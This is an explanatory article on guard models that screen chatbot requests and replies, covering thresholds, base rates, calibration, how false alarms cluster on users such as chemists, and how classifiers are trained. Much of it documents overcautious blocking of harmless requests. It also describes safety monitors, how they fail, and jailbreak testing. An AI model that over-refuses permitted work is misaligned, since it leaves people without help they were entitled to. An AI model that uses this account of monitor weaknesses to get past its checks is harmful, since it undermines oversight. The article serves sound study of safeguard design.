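# Screening language-model outputs with a separate model, and the cost in wrongly refused requests

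## What screening by a separate model is

Screening by a separate model is a safeguard for chatbots and other products that run on large language models. The answering model writes the reply to the user, and a second model, the screening model, checks the request, the reply or both against the provider's rules. If either breaks the rules, the system withholds the reply, replaces it or sends the request to another model. Other names for the screening model include guard model, safety classifier, content filter and guardrail.

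Providers add this layer because answering models sometimes write things their developers trained them not to write. Every screening model also flags some harmless material, so some people with ordinary questions get no answer.

### One question on its way to an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners they must never mix. The question is harmless, and a good answer prevents accidents. But the answer has to name the combinations that give off toxic gas, so it resembles text that a screening model should stop. The user can be wrongly refused an answer at five points.

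1. The provider's software checks the form of the request before any model answers it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of developer documentation for the company's Claude models, lists input and copyright validation here, and a request that fails gets an error code.
2. A screening model judges the request before the answering model has written anything. It often reads more than the question. Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A chemistry paper attached to the chat could therefore set off a block that the question about cleaners would not.
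3. The answering model itself declines, or gives a warning and leaves out the detail.
4. A screening model checks the reply while the answering model is still writing and cuts it off partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard whatever text had already arrived.
5. The system holds the finished reply until a screening model has judged it.

At the last point, screening usually works by comparing a score with a threshold. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the filter blocks any turn whose harm score exceeds a set value. Instead of blocking a flagged turn, a system can have a model rewrite the reply and then screen the rewrite, or it can hand the request to a less capable model, which is called fallback.

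Agents are systems that act through tools such as a browser or a database, so there are more places to check. Microsoft's screening can check the user's input, the action an agent proposes to send to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output.

### What the screening model reads

Input screening judges the request alone. Response screening judges the reply alone. Exchange screening judges the reply together with the request that prompted it.

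The choice matters for the question about cleaners because a response screen receives the list of chemicals and the gases they produce without the sentence showing that the user wants to avoid them. Other replies look innocent until one reads the request. The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, addresses both problems in two steps. It first assesses the prompt on its own, as an input screen would, and then evaluates the reply in batches of tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) as they appear, each in the context of the whole conversation so far.

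Input screening cannot replace a check on the reply, because a harmless question can draw a harmful answer. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and gets the advice to steal one from a zoo. Their data suggest that this is no curiosity. Staff at Meta labelled 13,997 prompts and the replies to them, and marked 7,228 of the prompts but only 6,550 of the replies as safe. At least 678 safe prompts must therefore have had an unsafe reply. (An internal Meta model wrote those replies, and the researchers wanted a mix of cooperation and refusal, so the figure is not an estimate for any product on the market.)

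### Correct and mistaken judgements

Two facts determine the outcome of a screening decision: whether the content is in truth harmful, and whether the screening model flags it.

| | Screening model flags it | Screening model lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Correct block | Miss |
| Harmless content | False alarm | Correct release |

Letting the warning about cleaners reach the user is a correct release, and blocking it is a false alarm. If the user had asked how to gas a neighbour, blocking a detailed answer would be correct and releasing it would be a miss. Engineers also call a false alarm a false positive and a miss a false negative. Recall is the share of harmful items that the screening model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

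Hu and colleagues distinguish a filter label, which is the classifier's own verdict, from a harm label, which in their main benchmark came from trained annotators. The deployed system has only the filter label and acts on it. A provider has filter labels for all its traffic but harm labels just for whatever sample someone has reviewed, so it always has to estimate how often the filter raises false alarms in live use.

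A false-alarm figure means little unless the reader knows whether it counts blocks of harmless replies or blocks of harmless requests. In the tiger example, the system is right to block the reply, which advises robbing a zoo, but the person asked something harmless and got no answer. Hu and colleagues count this as a false positive of the whole system, because any final block of a harmless prompt is a failure for the person asking, whatever the reply would have been.

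### A refusal and a block

A chatbot can decline to help through a refusal or a block. In a refusal, the answering model writes a reply declining the request, and it can give a reason or help with part of what was asked. In a block, the screening model flags something and the surrounding software stops the reply, regardless of what the answering model had written or was about to write. The person asking about cleaners may get nothing even though the answering model had a sound warning ready. Over-refusal is the general term for declining a harmless request, whether through a refusal or a block.

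Users often cannot tell whether a classifier blocked an output or the model itself refused, partly because providers make blocks look like refusals. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes the common pattern as a classifier that screens each candidate output and replaces any it judges unsafe with a refusal. Anthropic also uses the word "refusal" for a classifier's intervention, which it marks in the response with the stop reason "refusal", while refusals that the model writes itself arrive as standard text. According to Anthropic's billing guide for its model Claude Fable 5, however, blocks and model refusals both carry that stop reason, and the developer has to check a separate category field to see which classifier intervened. These descriptions conflict, so even a developer with the raw response may be unsure which of the two occurred.

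According to Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked request to its Gemini models fails with an error, and the developer never receives the blocked content. Anthropic instead returns blocks as successful responses, and warns that monitoring based on error rates will miss them. Few end users see these status codes; most see a message written by the app's developer.

Reducing the number of harmless requests refused depends on knowing which model is responsible. An overcautious answering model can be retrained or given different instructions. If the screening model is at fault, it needs a different threshold or better training data, and changing the answering model may not help. The difference also affects how useful a refusal is to the user. Hu and colleagues gave annotators a relevance scale on which the highest score went to refusals that gave an explanation specific to the harmful prompt and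 offered a safe alternative, and the lowest to generic refusals that ignored what the user wanted.

### How separate the screening model is

The screening model is separate from both the user and the model that answers, but it seldom belongs to an outside organization. Anthropic, for example, screens its own models with its own classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues trained their exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and used it to screen Claude Opus 4, a model from the same family.

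Some companies buy the screening service from another company. In its *May 2026* release notes, the automation-software firm UiPath announced a harmful-content check for its customers' agents that uses Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Hu and colleagues used the same product in their main experiment to judge replies from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.1.

Maintenance is one of three recurring reasons for keeping the two jobs apart. Ball and Haupt point out that the provider can update the filter as its policies change while the answering model stays broadly capable. If a rule about weapons becomes stricter, for example, nobody has to retrain a model that also writes code and translates letters.

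A separate model can also specialise. Screening is a narrow task with a very short output, so a fairly small model may do it well enough. Inan and colleagues trained the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, which has seven billion parameters, for 500 steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

The last reason is that a screening model judges what the answering model wrote. Training makes an answering model tend to decline harmful requests, but it can still fail to decline a particular one. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) draws on an earlier argument that writing plausible continuations can conflict with avoiding harm, because a model that has begun a reply in an agreeable tone tends to continue in that tone. A screening model has no reply of its own to continue and only has to classify the text it is given.

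Ball and Haupt stress that adding a separate screening model makes the product's behaviour depend on how two models interact, and that developers who train one without regard to the other can increase both kinds of error.

### History, 2022 to 2026

Automatic text moderation is older than chatbots. Perspective API, for instance, scored the toxicity of online comments. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system for language models, an OpenAI classifier for both their inputs and outputs. According to the paper, OpenAI built it because providers want assurance that their models will not produce content their policies forbid, and because customers sometimes need control over content for sensitive uses such as education, or to protect a brand. The classifier covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm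 and harassment, with separate labels for the most severe forms of the first three.

Two of their observations are still relevant. Harmful content was rare. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. The system also made mistakes that reflected its training data more than the text. Earlier versions classified the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence, and the team had to add artificial examples to teach the model that naming a group is not an insult.

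In August 2023 Phute and colleagues tried a much simpler method that required no training. They pasted a reply into a fixed prompt, asked a language model whether the text was harmful, and used its yes-or-no answer as the verdict. The screening model could be a second copy of the model that wrote the reply. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as screening models on replies written by the same two models, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each.

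Recall was between 96% and 100% in every combination, but false alarms varied far more. GPT-3.5 raised none. Llama 2, when the question came before the text, flagged 42% of its own harmless replies and 80% of those from GPT-3.5, including an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. Putting the question after the text cut these shares to 9% and 38% without lowering recall. The recall figures deserve less weight because the team hand-picked explicitly harmful replies for at least the Llama 2 half of the test, and a judge would struggle more with borderline cases. Each model caught all 50 of the other's harmful replies but missed one or two of its own. That would suggest using a different model as the judge, since a model may share blind spots with its copy, but there are far too few cases to settle the question.

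Meta published Llama Guard in December 2023 and released its weights for anyone to run or retrain. Inan and colleagues at Meta had found that existing moderation services did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a model answers, enforced one fixed policy each, were available only through an online interface, could not be adapted by customers through further training, and used small models. They believed theirs was the first work to treat the screening of prompts and of responses as separate tasks. Llama Guard's input contains the policy, written as numbered categories with plain descriptions, along with the conversation and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the model's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. An operator can use the probability of that first word as a score and set a threshold for it.

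In 2026 such layers are common on the large commercial services. Anthropic uses safety classifiers on models including Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Microsoft applies its guardrail system to all the models Azure sells through its Foundry platform, except audio models. Google is a partial exception. It leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing the models' inherent safety. Only its protections against core harms, such as child endangerment, are always on.

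## How thresholds and base rates decide the number of wrongly blocked requests

Suppose a screening model gives the warning about household cleaners a harm score of 0.3 and a plan for gassing a neighbour a score of 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 allows the warning and blocks the plan. But a vaguer reply that is still dangerous might score only 0.25. To block it, the provider has to lower the threshold to, say, 0.2, which also blocks the warning about cleaners.

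Because the scores of harmful and harmless material overlap like this, no threshold removes both kinds of error. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into correct blocks and some correct releases into false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. The curve has the same two ends for every detector, as Axelsson (1999) points out for intrusion-detection software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. A detector that flags nothing has a recall and a false-alarm rate of zero, and one that flags everything has 100% for both. The provider's threshold selects a point between these ends, called the operating point.

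### Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

One way to choose the point is to say how bad each error is. Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange is harmful, $C_{fa}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{miss}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the exchange is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{fa}$. Releasing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{miss}$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

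$$p > \frac{C_{fa}}{C_{fa}+C_{miss}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule in a more general form that also accounts for the consequences of correct decisions. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%, and the system should block even an exchange that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that can reasonably refuse a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. A provider that sets a very low threshold deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones pass.

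The hard part of setting a threshold is deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad would block any exchange with at least a 1% risk of being harmful, while someone who thinks it is 9,999 times as bad would set the threshold at 0.01%. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the average exchange has a 0.01% risk, so the second person's rule would block everything that the screening model could not show to be safer than average.

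People can disagree this widely in good faith. A false alarm mostly harms the user, while a miss may harm third parties, and the provider who sets the threshold bears only part of either harm. The ratio between these harms also varies with the subject. Missing an insult does far less harm than missing a working recipe for a nerve agent, so it is hard to defend one threshold for both. Elkan makes a similar point about card payments, where approving a fraudulent transaction costs the amount of that transaction.

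Elkan also warns against measuring the two costs from different baselines. In a well-known German credit dataset, the cost is 1 for refusing a good borrower, 5 for lending to a bad one and 0 for refusing a bad one. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whether the applicant was good or bad, so the two refusal costs should be equal. A similar mistake in screening would be to count the full harm of an attack that might have happened anyway against a miss, but to count only the user's extra trouble in looking up the answer elsewhere against a false alarm.

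### When the score is not a probability

The cost rule needs a true probability, and a score between 0 and 1 may not be one. A screening model is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 20% of the exchanges it scores at 0.2 turn out to be harmful. The documentation of scikit-learn, a programming library for machine learning, says that one can in theory use the cost-based threshold without further tuning if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. (It illustrates this with costs of 1 and 5 and gives the threshold as 1/5, which is the ratio of the costs. The rule itself gives 1/6.)

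Screening models' confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of these models on 12 benchmarks. They rescaled the probabilities that each model gave to its two possible verdicts, such as "safe" and "unsafe", to add up to one. They then grouped the judgements by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of judgements that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of judgements in each group. Researchers usually regard an error above 10% as poor, and even the best models averaged 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on replies. Several models, including Llama Guard, made most of their judgements with a confidence above 90%.

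The size of the error also depended heavily on the text being screened. For Llama Guard, it ranged from 9.0% on one collection of requests to 68.1% on another. On replies, it was 10.5% when Llama 2 wrote them and 49.4% when a model called Solar did. A correction fitted to one kind of traffic could therefore be badly wrong for another.

Some screening models produce scores that leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. A version that gave only the label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which simple rescaling reduced to 1.5%.

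Even a perfectly calibrated model goes wrong when it moves to traffic with a different share of harmful material. Training sets often contain far more harm than real conversations do, because a model needs examples to learn from. Elkan gives the correction, which is easiest to follow in odds. Take a model calibrated on data that are half harmful, and put it in a service where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 in the training data. In the service, those odds have to be divided by 9,999, and the true probability is about 1%. Working backwards, the 0.1% threshold from the cost rule corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 91%. So a threshold that looks lenient on the screening model's own scale can be very strict in terms of actual risk. (The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that harmful and harmless exchanges each look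 the way they did in training.)

A provider can avoid most of this by running the screening model on labelled examples, counting the errors at each possible threshold and picking the threshold that gives the result it wants. The model then only has to rank harmful material above harmless material, and its scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers but made many wrong judgements with a confidence above 90%.

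A threshold chosen this way can flag a different share of harmless messages on traffic other than the provider's test traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Rates can also be lower on live traffic. Two systems that Cunningham and colleagues had set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

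Changing the answering model can have the same effect if the screening model is a probe, a small classifier that reads the answering model's internal activations instead of its text. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies thresholds that stay fixed while the answering model changes. It counts a threshold as damaged if its false alarms at least double or fall by at least half.

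### A million exchanges, a hundred of them harmful

The number of wrongly blocked requests depends on the false-alarm rate and the amount of harmless traffic, which is usually large. Suppose that 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful. This prevalence of one in 10,000 is assumed, not measured, though it is not far from the share of hateful threats that OpenAI's researchers found among prompts in 2022. If the screening model has a recall of 95%, we can then compare two false-alarm rates.

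| | False-alarm rate 0.05% | False-alarm rate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges let through | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | about 500 | about 3,800 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 16% | about 2.4% |
| Share of all traffic flagged | about 0.06% | about 0.39% |

Most of the people either screening model stops have done nothing wrong, even though both models sound excellent. This is because even a tiny fraction of the 999,900 harmless exchanges outnumbers the 95 that the system was right to block. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is.

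Precision is the share of blocks that are correct. The odds that a block is correct equal the odds that an exchange is harmful, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate. In the left-hand column, that is 1/9,999 times 1,900, or about 0.19, which corresponds to a precision of 16%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor other language models, includes in its scoring the precision at a base rate that is realistic for deployment.

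The formula also shows that lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than catching more harmful exchanges. If the screening model in the left-hand column caught all 100 harmful exchanges, the share of correct blocks would rise only from 16% to about 17%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 28%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for intrusion detection. He imagined a computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He worried that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms. When a screening model blocks automatically, nobody reviews its alarms first, so each mistake directly affects a user.

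Tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items hide how often flags would be wrong when harmful items are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images, then calculated that if only 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of one detector's flags would be correct. Only 13% would be correct for an ensemble of detectors, whose false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. This reversed the practical conclusion of the main comparison. Citation checking has a similar problem. In *HALLMARK* (2026), if 2% of references were faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

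The share of blocks that are correct depends on the assumed prevalence of harm in the million exchanges. With 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100, about 66% of the blocks in the left-hand column would be correct, and with ten, about 2%. The system would block about 500 harmless exchanges in every case. A provider that does not know how common harm is can therefore estimate how many harmless exchanges it will block, but not what share of its blocks they make up.

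A threshold can be right even if only a small share of its blocks are correct. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, a block is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.1%, and the 2.4% share of correct blocks is well above that. The better test is whether the additional blocks prevent enough misses. Going from 500 to 3,800 false alarms adds 3,300, so at that ratio the change would have to prevent at least four of the five remaining misses to be worthwhile. In the table it prevents none, so the second screening model is worse.

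### Flag rates and false-alarm rates

The two rates in the example come from published figures about Anthropic's classifiers, but neither is strictly a false-alarm rate. The 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues is a flag rate, the share of all queries, harmful or harmless, that the system refused. At that rate, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags. If 95 of those were correct, 405 would be false alarms, and the false-alarm rate would be a little over 0.04%.

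The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the earlier Anthropic study that Cunningham and colleagues built on. It is the increase in refusals when the classifiers were added to a model that already refused some requests by itself. The sample was 5,000 conversations, so the figure represents about 19 additional refusals, and it doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones.

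When harm is rare, the flag rate is close to the false-alarm rate and works as a rough upper limit on it. But when harmful traffic surges, for example because attackers send thousands of dangerous requests in a day, the flag rate jumps even though the system may not have blocked any more harmless users. A falling flag rate is also ambiguous, since the screening model may be raising fewer false alarms or missing more harm.

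### Small rates over many checks

A false-alarm rate of 0.05% means one false alarm in every 2,000 checks of harmless content, which hardly anyone would notice in a single conversation. But heavy users and agents go through many checks. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ of them is $1 - 0.9995^n$, or about 39% for 1,000 checks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, it would be about 98%. A single block can stop an agent's whole task, so for long tasks the rate per task matters more than the rate per check.

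False alarms add up in the same way when filters run side by side. Suppose five filters check each request, one each for violence, self-harm, weapons, fraud and hate, and any of them can block it. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors are independent, together they block $1-0.99^5$, or about 4.9%, of harmless requests. If all five wrongly blocked the same requests, the total would be only 1%. The total cannot exceed 5%, however the errors are related. A provider that wants to stay below 1% overall with five independent filters has to keep each filter's rate to about 0.2%.

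The number of wrongly blocked requests depends on how the filters are connected. In a cascade, a screening model that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to a stronger model, so a flag from the first model does not itself block a request. The first stage that Cunningham and colleagues describe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, a rate that would be far too high for a filter that blocks requests by itself.

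### Why false alarms fall on the same people

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, but real errors are not. For example, a screening model can flag harmless text because it contains a word that often appears in harmful training examples, and that word comes up again whenever the same person returns to the same work. If the screening model rereads the whole conversation at each turn, an attached paper that sets off one false alarm can also set off another at every later turn.

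Suppose 1,000 people have 1,000 harmless exchanges each, and 500 of the million exchanges end in a false alarm. If the false alarms were spread at random, about 390 people would get at least one, and only about two people would get more than three. If ten chemists got all of them, each chemist would get 50, or one for every 20 exchanges, and the other 990 people would get none. The average false-alarm rate is 0.05% in both cases. Clustering therefore lowers a typical user's chance of ever being blocked below the 39% given above, but makes the service much worse for a few people.

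Sharma and colleagues found this sort of unevenness in a screening system that targeted chemical weapons. On chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, it blocked an additional 3.4% of queries, about nine times the average increase of 0.38% on ordinary traffic. The false-alarm rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general examination benchmark, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Exam questions are not a sample of what chemists ask a chatbot, but someone whose work resembled the GPQA questions could expect about a quarter of their questions to be blocked, which the average would not show.

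Detectors with a broader target also have uneven false-alarm rates. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a detector called HERALD had an average false-alarm rate below 1.5% across seven sets of harmless prompts. With one of the four answering models, it flagged 6.1% of the general instructions in a set called Alpaca but none of the programming or school mathematics prompts. A provider could therefore lower the average by adding more mathematics to the test, without reducing the number of users' requests that are wrongly blocked.

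Harmless requests that share a subject with harmful ones are the hardest to screen correctly. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on pairs of requests with the same topic, one legitimate and one not. Its main probes blocked most of the legitimate requests, despite low false blocking on another benchmark. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows how much measured performance can depend on the choice of harmless prompts. One multimodal guard model's block rate was 85 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for ordinary harmless ones, but only 23 points higher than for deliberately difficult harmless ones. Its rate of wrongly blocked prompts was therefore 62 points higher for the difficult set than for the ordinary one. These studies show which users are likely to be wrongly blocked, but not how many, because neither estimates how often such requests occur in real use.

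### Choosing a point on the curve, and moving the curve

Sharma and colleagues did not put a price on either error when they set their thresholds. Their system had one classifier for requests and another for replies, each with its own threshold. They tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the pair with the highest recall on a set of jailbreak attempts (a jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should stop), as long as the whole system respected these ceilings:

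- on WildChat conversations with several turns, a false-alarm rate at most 0.5 percentage points higher than without the classifiers
- on WildChat conversations with a single turn, a false-alarm rate of at most 5%
- on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, a false-alarm rate at most 5 points higher than without the classifiers.

Because the ceilings apply to the system as a whole, the two classifiers share one allowance of false alarms. A stricter check on requests leaves less of it for the check on replies, and the search finds the division that stops the most jailbreaks. Nobody has to state whether a miss is 99 or 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Whoever sets the ceilings makes that judgement instead, since allowing 5% rather than 1% means accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses. The search maximises recall on attacks constructed around ten questions about chemical weapons,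 which may differ from recall on the harmful requests that arrive in practice.

Once the search has found the best pair of thresholds, changing them can raise recall further only by breaking a ceiling on false alarms. A better classifier can raise recall without adding false alarms, because it shifts the whole curve relating the two. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and compared their recall at fixed false-alarm limits. Recall rose with classifier size and with the amount of training data. When they held recall constant instead, false alarms on the chemistry questions generally fell as the classifiers grew. A provider can use such an improvement to reduce misses, false alarms or both.

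However, a change that improves one part of the curve can make another part worse. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested whether safety classifiers do better when they reason before answering. Overall accuracy went up, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, one fine-tuned classifier caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. A provider choosing by accuracy would have picked the version that catches about a third as many harmful items at that false-alarm rate.

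## How a screening model is built and told what to block

How well a screening model separates harmful from harmless text depends largely on how developers convey the provider's policy to it. They have three main ways to do this. They can train the model on requests and replies that people have labelled. They can write rules and have another language model generate training examples from them. Or they can give the written policy to a reasoning model, which rereads it for every judgement.

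Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the list with the strictest controls, but researchers have also attached part of the molecule to antibodies that bind to cancer cells and tested the combination as a drug. Suppose a nursing student asks how the antibody delivers the toxin to a tumour and why patients had side effects. A good answer would not help anyone make or use a weapon, so it would be a false alarm if the screening model blocked it.

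### Learning the policy from labelled examples

In the oldest method, people label requests and replies under a policy, and the model is trained to match those labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier trained this way is never given the policy, so it has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

Llama Guard is a partial exception, because its input includes a list of categories that an operator can edit. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* still counts it among the "prebaked" models, which come with fixed definitions of unsafe content. That description is partly right, because Llama Guard learned much about the limits of each category from examples that Meta's staff labelled. WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, also detects whether a reply is a refusal. A screening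 model that can't tell refusals from harmful replies may flag an answer that declines a dangerous request.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, a successor to Llama Guard and WildGuard. Those models generate their verdicts as text, one token at a time. LeanGuard, which has only 395 million parameters, is an encoder that reads the whole exchange at once and condenses it into a single list of numbers. Three small classifiers then use that list to predict whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply complies with the request.

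Na trained LeanGuard on 127,465 labelled examples and scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. Its average F1 was about 83. It still reached 81.4 with a quarter of the training data, and 80.6 when Na deliberately corrupted 30% of the labels. A model of this kind can therefore be trained on far fewer examples, and it tolerates a fair amount of careless labelling. Consistent errors are a bigger problem than random ones, because if the labellers all misread a rule in the same way, the model will learn their misreading.

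Whether the classifier flags the nursing student's question depends on how ricin appeared in the training data. If nearly every example that mentioned ricin was a request for a recipe, the classifier will probably flag the question, much as OpenAI's early classifier flagged the phrase "black women". If ricin never appeared, the classifier will probably pass the question because of its medical vocabulary, but it might also pass a harmful question in similar language. To correct either error, the developer has to find or write new examples, label them and retrain the model.

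### Generating the examples from a constitution

Sharma and colleagues replaced most of the manual labelling with a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. They turned this list into a training set for their chemical-weapons classifiers in six steps.

1. The team writes the rules. The restricted list covers any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising a Schedule 1 chemical, and about getting round export controls and the screening of orders. The permitted list includes common medicines, the storage of household chemicals and the chemistry of fireworks.
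2. A language model writes requests that span the categories, then harmful and harmless replies to each request. The team uses a version trained to be helpful without any training to avoid harm, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write many of the examples.
3. Another language model removes accidental refusals, which even the helpful version sometimes produces. A refusal filed as a harmful reply would teach the classifier the wrong lesson.
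4. Software multiplies the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and recasting them as known types of jailbreak. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
5. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless requests and replies, which came from contractors and not from Anthropic's users.
6. The team trains one classifier for requests and another for replies. The request classifier receives the text inside a description of the task and learns to complete it with a verdict, while the reply classifier learns to give a score after every token.

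Classifiers built on a model that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, did better than those built on the finished chatbot. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's safety training interferes with the classifier's narrower task. For instance, a chatbot may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, whereas this constitution restricts only chemical weapons.

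More training data did not always help. For an earlier version, the team had a language model invent new attacks and harmless counterparts. The team did not use these examples to train the later classifiers because the supposedly harmless ones were so close to the restricted categories that they made the labels unreliable.

The main advantage over manual labelling is speed. When the policy changes, the team edits the list, generates new examples and retrains, without relabelling thousands of conversations by hand. But the classifier learns only from examples, and a language model wrote most of them. If real users ask about a subject in ways the examples don't cover, the classifier can misjudge their requests even though the written rule is clear.

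### Why the list of permitted content matters

If a constitution listed only forbidden content, the generated examples would all concern chemical weapons, and the harmless examples would come from the general pool, which contains little about chemistry. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by treating chemistry itself as harmful. In use, it would then give high scores to questions about bleach and fertiliser. To keep false alarms within limits, the provider would have to raise the threshold, which would let more harmful requests through, lowering recall.

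Sharma and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. In appendix E.5 of their paper, they trained classifiers without the harmless examples generated from the permitted list, but kept the general pool of harmless text. Including the generated examples improved robustness, meaning how well the classifiers caught jailbreak attempts, by over 40%. The team's explanation is that these examples help the classifier recognise the harmless queries used to set its thresholds. (The paper does not mention replacing the examples it removed, so some of the gain may simply come from having more harmless text.)

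A follow-up experiment divided the permitted list into three groups:

- harmless chemistry
- harmless subjects outside chemistry, such as making a sandwich
- harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as phishing and fake IDs.

Removing any one group made the classifiers worse, especially the one for replies, and no single group was the most important for both. Phishing is on the list of permitted content because these classifiers have to detect only chemical weapons, and without such examples they could learn to flag anything that sounds criminal. Other safeguards have to deal with phishing.

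Developers can also add to the list when the classifier makes mistakes. In preliminary experiments, the team found harmless subjects that one version of the classifier tended to block, added them to the constitution and retrained the classifier. This reduced false alarms.

The student's question about ricin resembles entries on both lists. The permitted list includes the chemistry behind common medicines and current research on cancer treatments, so the generator should have produced harmless examples similar to the question. But an experimental drug is not a common medicine, and the restricted list covers integrating a Schedule 1 chemical with a "delivery mechanism", which is close to the student's wording. A classifier trained on these lists would probably let the question through, though with a higher score than most medical questions. Technical wording also raises the risk of a false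 alarm, as the classifiers' results on graduate-level chemistry questions showed. Adding "how researchers have used toxins as medicines" to the permitted list would be a sensible correction, but it would take effect only after retraining.

A follow-up question about how laboratories purify the ricin for such a drug would fall under production, so a classifier that had learned the constitution correctly would block it even if a pharmacist asked. Better training would not change this, because the refusal would follow from the policy.

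### Reading the policy at run time

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Anyone can download their weights. Each model takes a written policy and the content to judge, writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought), and then gives a verdict. Users can change the policy by editing a text file, without retraining the model. A games forum could screen for posts about cheating, and a shopping site for fake reviews.

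The user guide recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The criteria should describe both what violates the policy and what is safe, and the examples should be borderline cases of each. Permitted content has the same role here as in a constitution. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* announced a set of ready-made policies in this form. The policy on dangerous activities, which the guide reproduces, begins with what is allowed, such as asking why a viral challenge is dangerous.

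The models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but OpenAI's early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens work best. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". It also reports that adding more policies to the same prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy.

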